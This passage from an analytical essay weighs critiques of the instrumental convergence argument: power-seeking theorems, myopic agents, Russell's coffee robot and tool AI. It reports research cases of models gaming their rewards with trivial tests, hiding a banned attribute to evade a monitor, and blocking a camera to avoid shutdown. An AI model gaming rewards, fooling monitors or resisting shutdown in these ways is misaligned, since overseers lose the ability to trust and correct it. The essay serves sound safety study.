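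The general theorem extends this idea to cases where, after some relabelling of states, going right makes possible every future that going left does, and perhaps others, and the agent has no other way to reach either set of futures. Going right is then optimal on at least as many shuffles as going left. This is what "most" means in the theorem, so a tie counts. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later strengthened the result for a small environment from the original paper, raising the proven minimum share of shuffles on which a patient agent avoids shutdown from half to three-quarters. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

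The theorem gets its connection with power from a definition. The power of a state is roughly the value that an agent starting there could attain, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (*V* − *R*).

Here *V* is the most that the agent can earn from that state onwards, and *R* is the reward for the state itself. The formula subtracts *R* because power should concern only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, the passage has a power of 3/4 and shutdown has a power of 1/2, whatever γ is. Yet a very impatient agent enters the passage only half the time, because it cares more about the passage itself than about where it leads. An agent can therefore have a chance to gain power and almost no reason to do so.

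### Dreamland

Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent can settle in whichever it likes best. A patient agent will now enter the passage only if the best of the twelve states it could stay in permanently is one of the three rooms, so the probability that it enters falls from 3/4 to 3/12.

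Thorstad argues that if defenders accept this result, the danger is easy to remedy, since designers could teach their AIs about Dreamland and most of the AIs would go there and stay. If defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all nine states are much the same, they give up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

In the example, if the agent values all nine dream states equally, they count as one and the probability of going on returns to 3/4. But if it also values the three rooms equally, that probability is only 1/2. A defender who counts the rooms separately and the dream states together needs a reason that doesn't depend on the desired answer. Lakatos's Rho had the same problem when he accepted only the description of the urchin that fitted Euler's formula. One obvious reason is that most goals people might give an AI would distinguish between the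 rooms but not between the dream states. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the content of goals, and the theorem was supposed to need no such claim.

### Proving one thing and needing another

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting. They show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them. But the argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to think an AI would try. Turner and colleagues address this with a conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They openly label it a conjecture, but anyone who cites the theorem as proof that AIs will seize resources goes beyond what they proved.

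The definition of power makes this an easy mistake. In the theorem, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve whatever goals it might have. An agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea gains power in this sense when it becomes better able to do so. Whether it would take power from people depends on what it wants and what obstacles it faces. Removing people might even reduce its options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

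Thorstad's remaining objection is that the share of shuffles in which an agent avoids shutdown does not show how likely the agent is to avoid it. Suppose a patient agent values shutdown at 4 and the three rooms at 3, 2 and 1. It will shut down. Of the 24 ways to arrange those four numbers, 18 would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the arrangement it has. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Thinking of further crimes, such as blackmail and murder, would greatly increase the share of arrangements that favour crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one.

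This is the typicality assumption, that an agent's goal resembles the goals counted in the theorem. Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process, so their result cannot support the assumption. Thorstad also argues that a superintelligence, even with far from perfect training, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That too is a claim about how training works, and his comparison with a decent human being does little to establish it.

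### Turner's second thoughts

Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorem, became one of its sharper critics. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of alignment people want, though in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he still described optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his blog post about the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, the kind of model described above). He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

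Turner complains that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the model, the agent wants reward and gets as much of it as possible. In actual reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that adjusts the system during training, and the finished system may have learned to want something else or not to maximise anything. A theorem about agents that maximise their reward functions may therefore not apply to systems trained with rewards. Turner's note does well on the test of openness because it warns readers about applying the theorem and leaves the original text for them to judge.

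By then Turner had already tried to drop the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and that the real world is not fully observable. They consider decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, and find that the important property is being "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting redirects the procedure towards different outcomes. This resembles the moment in Lakatos's classroom when someone notices that the proof for convex solids never used convexity. The new theorem covers more agents and comes closer to identifying the feature the argument relies on. But it is still a result about the number of settings, so it doesn't establish which settings training will produce.

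### What randomly chosen desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants defenders the typicality assumption for the sake of argument. He supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks what such an AI would probably do. He assigns a random value to every way the world might turn out, and no world is more likely to please the agent than any other. The values are independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

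In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result has the value of that result, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected value is the average of four random values, so it usually lies nearer the middle. On Gallow's assumptions, which here include values that follow a bell curve, the uncertain act's expected value varies half as widely as the certain act's. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several options.

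Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Changing its desires leads to only one world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the changed world is the best only 1/3 of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, although Gallow notes that in some decisions an agent would do better to change.

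The same mechanism produces a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for any of four later ones, it will take today's only if that is the best of the five. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. With at most three rounds there are four plans, and only one never involves pulling the trigger. An agent that is equally likely to adopt each plan therefore has a 3/4 chance of risking its life.

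Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list: survival, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An agent that improved its own mind, for example, might leave more to chance, because it would not know what it would choose afterwards. A defender might reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things with only minor drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor assumes something about the agent's desires. He adds that even a real bias may not make an act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

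These results depend on Gallow's odd way of drawing desires at random. An agent that cares only about paperclips values all worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, which almost never happens when the value of each world is drawn independently. Nearly all of Gallow's agents have desires with no pattern, while the agents in Bostrom's examples have simple goals that more resources would help them achieve. So Gallow's results may be a poor guide to the systems people build, for the same reason that Thorstad doubts the theorem of Turner and colleagues. Gallow sets aside the objection that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, and he concludes that researchers need to study what AI systems will want.

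### What it takes to promote a goal

Bostrom's thesis also relies on the idea that some means raise an agent's chances of success. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what baseline they are raised from. Philosophers who say that an act promotes a goal by making success more probable need such a baseline, and the obvious candidates fail. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Then doing nothing guarantees success but does not count as promoting it, because it does not raise the probability of success above the baseline.

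Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative whenever we say that an act promotes a goal. Doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other would. In his example, a man called Brett will probably do better, whatever he wants, by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear him unless those are his only choices.

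Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better for almost any goal than acquiring none, but an AI would rarely have to choose between the two. The alarming claim is that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, and Sharadin thinks this is false. For example, if he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar is as good as a million.

He also considers another account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. Having a million dollars doesn't bring the world closer to one in which the agent has gum, so this account doesn't help Bostrom either. This objection seems less serious for the thesis, because Bostrom wrote explicitly about the chances of success.

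The gum is a local counterexample because it refutes the step from "resources help" to "more resources always help more". Bostrom could answer that extra resources would make the agent a little surer of getting its gum, but, as with the 32 paperclips, such small gains are easy to outweigh. It would be better to accept the counterexample and restrict the claim to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources are always useful. That would be lemma-incorporation, because the new condition comes from the step that failed.

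Sharadin resists even the restricted claim, because something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. He would gladly have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life chasing them, and trying to get extreme resources may fail in ways that trying to get moderate ones does not. This is a fair point about the drawbacks of pursuit, but it has less force for an AI that is almost certain to succeed. He also points out that nobody has shown that open-ended goals make up a large share of possible goals. A defender who adopts the restriction therefore has to argue that people will build AIs with open-ended goals.

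### A conjecture, a counterexample and a repair

Of everyone who has written on instrumental convergence, Tarsney comes closest to Lakatos's method. He wants a result more general than the earlier theorems, so he uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each plan an agent could follow gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then asks what an agent with a random goal would choose. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goal is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out only complete indifference.

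There are several ways to make "a wider range" precise, and he examines four.

| Definition | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Between X and Y, a random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends the lotteries of Y in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X, but not always more likely |
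| Permuted interiority | X extends a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries in every direction | more likely to choose X |

The reason for relabelling is that few real choices satisfy inclusion. Someone who can have an apple or a pear seems to have more power than someone who can only have a plum, but the first person's options don't include the plum. If we don't know what an agent wants, it seems natural to ignore which fruit is which. One might then expect a random agent to be more likely to choose the position with more power, as it is under plain inclusion.

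Tarsney gives a counterexample in which an agent can go up or down. Going up leads to outcome 1 with a probability of 1/2, outcome 2 with 1/3 and outcome 3 with 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, whose probabilities in the same order are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to do either. Only agents who would go down anyway prefer the extra lottery, so adding it doesn't affect whether any agent goes up or down.

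The repair requires the extra lotteries to extend the range in every direction. The argument compares a position Y with a relabelled copy of it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a random agent is as likely to prefer Y as the copy. Some possible agents value the two equally, and if position X surrounds the copy on every side, it offers them something strictly better than either. It also offers something better to agents who are nearly indifferent but slightly prefer Y. These agents would choose Y over the copy but X over Y, so a random agent is more likely to prefer X to Y than the reverse.

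The new condition comes from the step that failed. In the counterexample the additional option attracted no new agents, and the condition guarantees that it will attract some. Tarsney had already used this condition, interiority, to strengthen the result about plain inclusion, so he did not invent it just for this case. He also keeps the weaker claim that a random agent is never less likely to choose more power, which the counterexample does not refute. This is a good example of lemma-incorporation, although nobody had publicly defended the conjecture he refuted, so he had no reputation to protect. His condition may be stricter than necessary, much as Beta's restriction to convex solids excluded many that satisfy Euler's formula. Tarsney says that somewhat weaker conditions would do.

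### Is the thesis true by definition?

Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, more of it never hurts. But he thinks power is then useful only in the way free birthday candles are, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent AIs will have birthday candles. Such a definition guarantees the claim it was meant to help prove, as Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron does.

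Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not tautologies. Gallow's definition depends on the agent's own ends, but we can compare two sets of lotteries without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney's counterexample to permuted inclusion supports his reply, because a claim that is true by definition has no counterexamples. He adds that his results also cover cases where gaining power carries a risk. If a position gives more power in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

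Tarsney also argues that the results cover familiar examples. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. A dead agent can no longer choose, so it faces a single lottery. He suggests that a living agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more.

Tarsney's result seems to contradict Gallow, who finds no general bias towards survival. The two disagree because Gallow lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about. His agent might value a world in which it is dead differently from an otherwise identical world in which it is alive and idle. Staying alive and doing nothing would then be no substitute for dying, and the lotteries open to a survivor would no longer include the one it would get by dying. Tarsney's result therefore relies on an agent that cares about final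 outcomes and not about the acts that lead to them. Tarsney also discusses agents that care about their acts, such as one averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect that aversion than an attraction to power, so the agent might still be more likely to choose more power. He leaves the details to future work.

So Tarsney's thesis passes the test of content, but its precision narrows its scope. He admits that real choices rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, because almost every action rules out something that another would leave possible. Survival and free information fit the definitions only after some idealisation, and resources fit them even less easily.

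### Choices that no ranking covers

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent would choose. His example has four outcomes and two kinds of control over them. The agent can either eliminate one outcome and have a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets an expected value of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by promoting a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 by eliminating one of the others and 1/2 by promoting its favourite. Which kind of control a random agent will probably choose therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and we cannot know that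 if we are totally ignorant of their goals. A defender who says an AI will choose whichever option gives it more power may be making no prediction in cases like this.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please. No agent will ever have that much control, but coming close would be nearly as attractive. Such an agent will therefore be tempted to seek power unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. This agrees with Carlsmith's comparison between a takeover and the best harmless alternative. If AIs have many rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively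 little about them.

Even absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but each would accept any other toppings a friend suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, and Tarsney does not work out how often that leads an agent to disempower others.

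He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be even roughly random. He remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but supporting that figure would take an argument about how people choose and train their systems. He says his results leave open the possibility that those systems will predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

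## Does an agent that cares only about the near future refute instrumental convergence?

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives a short version of Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged. A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay alive, and Russell thinks this is true of "any goal whatsoever". A myopic agent, which gives little or no weight to anything beyond the near future, looks like a counterexample because it may have nothing to gain from surviving once the coffee is on the table.

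### Before and after the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019) reproduces a Facebook thread in which Russell defended the argument against Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook. Russell described a simple model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk from the human, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

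LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that you can then turn it off. But in Russell's example, the human threatens the robot before it has brought the coffee. The thread then turned mostly to whether designers would be foolish enough to leave out safeguards.

In December 2022, a researcher who writes as davidad returned to the question of timing in a post called *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. He pointed out that theorists usually give their hypothetical agents goals with no time limit, though they don't have to.

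### How patient does the agent have to be?

Suppose that people want to switch an agent off. If it lets them, it earns a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it resists, it earns nothing now, because it is busy resisting, but it earns 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, resisting is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 9 and the agent resists being switched off. If γ is 0.4, it comes to about 0.67, which is less than 1, so the agent doesn't resist. The two choices are equally good when γ is 0.5. The agent with the lower discount factor may be just as intelligent and foresee everything it is giving up, but it doesn't value those things enough to resist.

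Patience matters in Russell's model too, if pressing the button takes time. Suppose the robot can fetch the coffee now, with a 1 per cent risk that the human switches it off first, or spend one step pressing the button and then fetch the coffee safely. Fetching it now is worth 0.99 and pressing the button first is worth γ, so the robot presses only if γ is above 0.99. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if the robot doesn't mind waiting or pressing the button takes no time. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side in the thread, objected instead that attacking people invites them to retaliate, which challenges the assumption that pressing the button has no drawback. Russell answered, correctly, that the model as he had defined it didn't include retaliation.

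A low discount factor gives less protection than it seems to. If each later step is worth *R* instead of 1, the agent resists whenever γ is above 1/(1 + *R*). For *R* = 10 the threshold is about 0.09, and for *R* = 1,000 it is about 0.001. An agent that gives the future very little weight could still resist if it expected large enough gains, as a superintelligence might.

A goal with a fixed end, the kind davidad considered, is different because nothing after the end counts, however large it is. Imagine a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes and can earn between 0 and 1 point each minute, for a maximum of 10. Its designers add a penalty of 1,000 points if it is still running when the time is up. Any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of incurring the penalty loses more than 10 points to it on average, so the robot would do better to shut down reliably, even if it folded nothing.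 If a reliable way to shut down exists, the best plan therefore leaves at most a 1 per cent chance that the robot is still running at the end. Designers can make this limit as small as they like by increasing the penalty.

The robot might still resist people during its ten minutes. If it could make itself safe from interference in two minutes, davidad calculates that this would be worth doing when the risk of an early shutdown was above 20 per cent. But the robot would have no reason to start taking over the world if that needed at least a day.

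A robot that cares only about the near future is a global counterexample to Russell's wording, "any goal whatsoever", because one goal that gives no lasting reason for survival is enough to refute it. Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, so the robot is only a local counterexample there. It refutes the horizon assumption in his argument but not the thesis itself, unless short-sighted agents turn out to be a large share of the agents he had in mind.

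### "Basically a rock"

In reply to cases like this, some people deny that the short-sighted agent is a proper agent. In one online discussion, someone asked about superintelligent AIs with a time horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, or of zero. The answer was that people would probably not build the first, because human preferences reach further ahead, and that the second would never do anything and so would be "basically a rock".

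The remark about what people will build is a fair point about application. The comparison with a rock is also fair if a horizon of zero means no outcome counts, because the AI would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. But extending the comparison to every agent with a discount factor of zero would be monster-barring. Such an agent still cares about the reward for its present action and can be very good at getting that reward.

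A commenter on davidad's post described a less obvious way of barring these agents. Many models of advanced AI include an infinite horizon in the definition, so a short-sighted AI doesn't count as advanced within the model. Delta did much the same when he defined "polyhedron" to include the theorem's requirements. A model with an infinite horizon is harmless as long as people remember that the horizon was a choice. The theorem by Turner and colleagues is better in this respect because it includes γ as an explicit variable.

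Another participant in these debates suggested that a rational agent should end up with a discount rate that "matches reality", such as the rate at which paperclips decay. An agent can use the decay rate to predict how many paperclips will be left next year, but the rate doesn't determine how much the agent cares about those paperclips, which is part of its final goal. Someone who insists that every sufficiently rational mind must care about the distant future is claiming that intelligence rules out a large class of goals, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

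### An exception, or a condition?

The GreaterWrong article on instrumental convergence grants that more resources would not help a bounded agent, which tries to have little impact on the world and can achieve its goals with limited effort in a limited region of space and time. It calls this a special case that designers would have to work to produce, and warns that if they failed, the agent would revert to the default.

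This is better than Beta's method of listing exceptions without consulting the proof. The article gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every available joule of energy: for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. Once the laundry is folded and the time is up, there is no better plan, so the exception arises because the argument's condition fails.

The claim about design effort is harder to accept. The article supports it by arguing that most goals expressible in a simple language are unbounded. That may be true, but designers don't choose goals at random, and in some kinds of training they can make an agent short-sighted just by setting the discount factor γ to zero. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has written about myopia, has remarked that people already know how to build short-sighted optimisers if they don't care whether these can compete with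 other systems. Whether they can compete, and whether the trained system ends up with the goals its designers intended, are separate difficulties.

A defender can also make the horizon an explicit condition, so that the thesis covers only goals that reach far enough ahead. This is lemma-incorporation, and it passes the test of origin because the sum above shows where the argument fails when γ is too low. For Bostrom it also passes the test of openness, because his 2012 paper already stated the assumption. A defender of Russell's wording cannot cite an earlier statement of it, and so should say that the claim has changed.

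The thesis cannot be shown to be wrong if the only evidence that an agent's goal reaches "far enough" ahead is that the agent seeks power. To avoid this, one has to estimate separately how long the agent would take to gain power and benefit from it, then compare this with how far ahead its goal reaches. In davidad's example, gaining power and benefiting from it would take a day, while the goal reaches only ten minutes ahead.

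Whether the robot has reason to seek power can depend on its surroundings, even if the robot itself stays the same. davidad notes that it might live among agents with longer plans, who would help with the laundry today in return for a favour that serves them next year. The robot would then have a reason to seek long-term power on their behalf, although it cares about nothing after the tenth minute. The condition for instrumental convergence therefore has to be that seeking power benefits the agent within its horizon, and trade can make that benefit arrive sooner.

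### Training an AI to be short-sighted

The agents in these examples have stipulated goals. In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers make the training itself short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to set something up now and benefit from it later. MONA scores each action only by its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later, based on the overseer's judgement rather than on how things turned out.

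The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer. Its programs scored well on these tests but badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

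In another, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped triggering the monitor but hid the nationality in its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, more gloomily than the identical finances of a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it made about as many correct decisions as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

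The remaining environment is the closest to Russell's robot. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, so an agent that first pushes one in front of the camera, in effect disabling its off-switch, can keep the episode going and score twice. The agent that optimised only one step ahead did not block the camera, but it began to do so as the researchers lengthened the horizon.

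That result fits the horizon assumption very well, because the agent started to avoid shutdown when the researchers changed how far ahead it optimised. But they computed its behaviour with an exact planning method on a tiny grid, so the result shows little about what a large trained system would do. The experiments with language models had only two steps each.

The researchers also made the method fail. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a score for what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The hidden signals about nationality returned, even though γ was still zero. As with the laundry robot's trading partners, the reward for acting now depended on a later outcome.

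### What the training rewards and what the system wants

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA's objective, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They do not claim that a system trained this way will have no long-range aims. Their method removes one reason for such aims to develop, but the system could acquire them from elsewhere, for example from a "character" its developers have given it. Farquhar and colleagues also note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs although their initial training rewards them only for predicting the next word or word fragment.

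Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, make the same distinction in different terms. They separate myopic training, which is how developers score a system, from myopic cognition, which is how the system thinks, and the first does not guarantee the second. Myopic cognition is attractive partly because it might prevent deception. A system that hides its real aims during training to pursue them later gives something up now for a future benefit, which a truly short-sighted agent has no reason to do. But they warn that this reassurance can fail in several ways.

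Their standard example of a safe short-sighted agent is one that imitates a human. Xu and Hubinger explain that it would never imitate badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. davidad objects that people make long-term plans and seek power, so a faithful imitator may do so too.

The length of the tasks a model can complete does not show how far into the future its goals extend. A model that can finish work that would take a person a month might not care about anything after the work is done, and a model that answers a question in a second could in principle choose its words for their effect on the next century. A forecast of power-seeking therefore needs separate evidence about what the model cares about.

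Ordinary training on month-long tasks teaches a system to accept losses early in the month for rewards at the end, but never rewards it for anything that happens the month after. If a system came to care about the month after, it would be because of how it generalised from its training. For example, rewarding a system for running a project well might make it want to finish the project, or want the company to prosper indefinitely, and it could behave identically in either case until the project ended. One could look for a difference by offering the system some advantage after its present task is over in exchange for doing the task slightly worse.

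Hubinger thinks there may be a simple kind of myopia that would let AIs do all the powerful things people want without giving them a reason to deceive. Critics have answered that a mind able to think about distant consequences will by default come to care about them. They could be right about how training works, but they need evidence from training. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can't infer that a system cares about the distant future from its skill at predicting it.

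### Would short-sighted systems be useful enough?

A short-sighted system can contribute to a long project if someone else supplies the foresight. In MONA, the overseer supplies it, and the drawback is that the system learns only those far-sighted moves whose value the overseer can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for the Go program AlphaGo to learn a move like "Move 37", which it played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert players at the time but turned out to be brilliant.

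They don't recommend MONA for present systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They think much more capable systems might need it. But an overseer would be least able to appreciate the best ideas of those systems, so the method would sacrifice the most performance when it was most needed. A company that used it could lose customers to a competitor that trained its systems on results.

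Some people in online debates expect that AI systems will normally be short-sighted anyway, because the easiest products to train and sell are ones that do a definite job and hand over the result. Others reply that even if a company always builds systems with the shortest horizon that will do the job, it will keep lengthening that horizon as customers ask for bigger jobs. Both could be right at different times. A policy of building only short-sighted systems would then just delay the problem, unless people used the time to learn how to make longer-sighted systems safe.

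Some work may also be impossible to divide into short pieces for an overseer to approve. People worried about catastrophe sometimes hope that a safe AI could protect the world from dangerous ones. davidad doubts that a time limit would make such an AI safe, because any combination of abilities and time that is enough to save the world would also be enough to take control of it. A ten-minute limit may be safe for a robot that folds laundry, while a week might be far too long for a superintelligence.

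## Are systems without goals counterexamples, or were they never covered?

The laundry robot has a goal, though it lasts only ten minutes. Some capable systems don't seem to have any goals, and a system without final goals can't have instrumental ones. Such systems might refute the instrumental convergence thesis, or the thesis might never have covered them.

### A program that only plans routes

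In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which warned of dangers from AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his objection that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It shows a route, and the user decides whether to drive it.

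Karnofsky once sketched a general tool of this kind in a few lines of code. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score. Changing only the last line, so that the program carries out that action instead of reporting it, would make it an agent. The original version doesn't compare the consequences of reporting one thing with those of reporting another, so it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

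Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system required a goal. Although he wrote about systems "of any design", he had therefore excluded tools like Google Maps four years before Karnofsky described them. Bostrom's thesis is also limited to intelligent agents, so a defender who says that it doesn't cover such tools is not barring a monster. But the defender then has to keep to that narrow meaning. Most people would call Google Maps a kind of AI, and someone who hears that advanced AI will resist being switched off may not realise that the warning excludes such systems.

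*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* calls the systems Karnofsky had in mind "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which is a reasonable description, since an oracle only answers questions. Some people in the debate that followed argued that any program able to solve general problems must have the goal of finding the action that scores highest. This is monster-adjustment, because it makes the tool fit the claim that intelligent systems have goals only by redefining "having a goal" as running a search. A goal in that sense gives a program no reason to acquire anything.

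Chess programs are a more awkward case because Omohundro's favourite example was a chess-playing robot. They have played chess better than any human for years, but a critic pointed out that nobody had seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory for its analysis. The obvious explanation is that chess programs search only among chess moves, so they don't meet Carlsmith's condition that the search include plans for taking power.

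Some defenders answered that a chess program shows instrumental convergence within chess, because it keeps making moves that are useful in many plans. That may be true, but Omohundro predicted a robot that breaks into other machines. Counting such moves as a success for his prediction is rather like Rho's recount of the urchin's faces, which made a counterexample fit Euler's formula. Defenders would do better to state openly that the thesis applies only when the agent's search includes actions outside the game.

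Restricting a program's moves may not always restrict its effects, though. In one speculative example, a chess program that learns how to search might learn to search very widely early in a game because this improves its later play. The wide search uses up the computer's memory, and the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program would then have gained resources without representing the programs it displaced.

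### Services and simulated characters

Eric Drexler, an engineer, suggested in 2019 that highly capable AI might consist of many separate services. Each would have a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a component or training another service. Together they could do almost everything people expect of a superintelligent agent, including improving AI itself, although no single service would have a far-reaching goal.

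A language model trained to predict text can continue a story whose characters have plans and desires. *Simulators* (2022), by a writer called janus, suggests that the model simulates these characters rather than being one of them, somewhat as the laws of physics govern people without having their aims.

Drexler's individual services may well be agents. A service that designs a component can try one plan after another until the design works. It fails the horizon assumption, because its goal does not extend beyond the finished design. The collection of services could be extremely capable and still meet no part of the agency assumption, because nothing in it chooses actions for the sake of an overall goal. But people could connect the services so that they pursue one. Armstrong's oracle had no goal of its own, but it became part of a dangerous agent once someone connected it to a simple machine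 whose goal was to get paperclips.

Whether a simulator is a counterexample or was never covered depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. As one participant in a later debate put it, a box drawn around the language model alone may contain nothing that resembles a worrying desire, but a larger box may contain an agent if it includes a program that keeps asking the model for the next step towards some target and then carries it out. Both descriptions are accurate, just as the urchin has both 12 star-shaped faces and 60 triangular ones. The relevant system for a forecast is the one that acts. If a simulated swindler can send real emails, the victims lose real money, and a critic who replied that only a simulator was involved would be adjusting the monster in the other direction.

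### A trader who goes round in circles

Tools, services and simulators would matter less if capable systems had to become agents with consistent goals. Several defenders have argued that they must, because people could exploit any system with inconsistent preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It will pay 1 coin to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 10 coins.

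| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Coins left |
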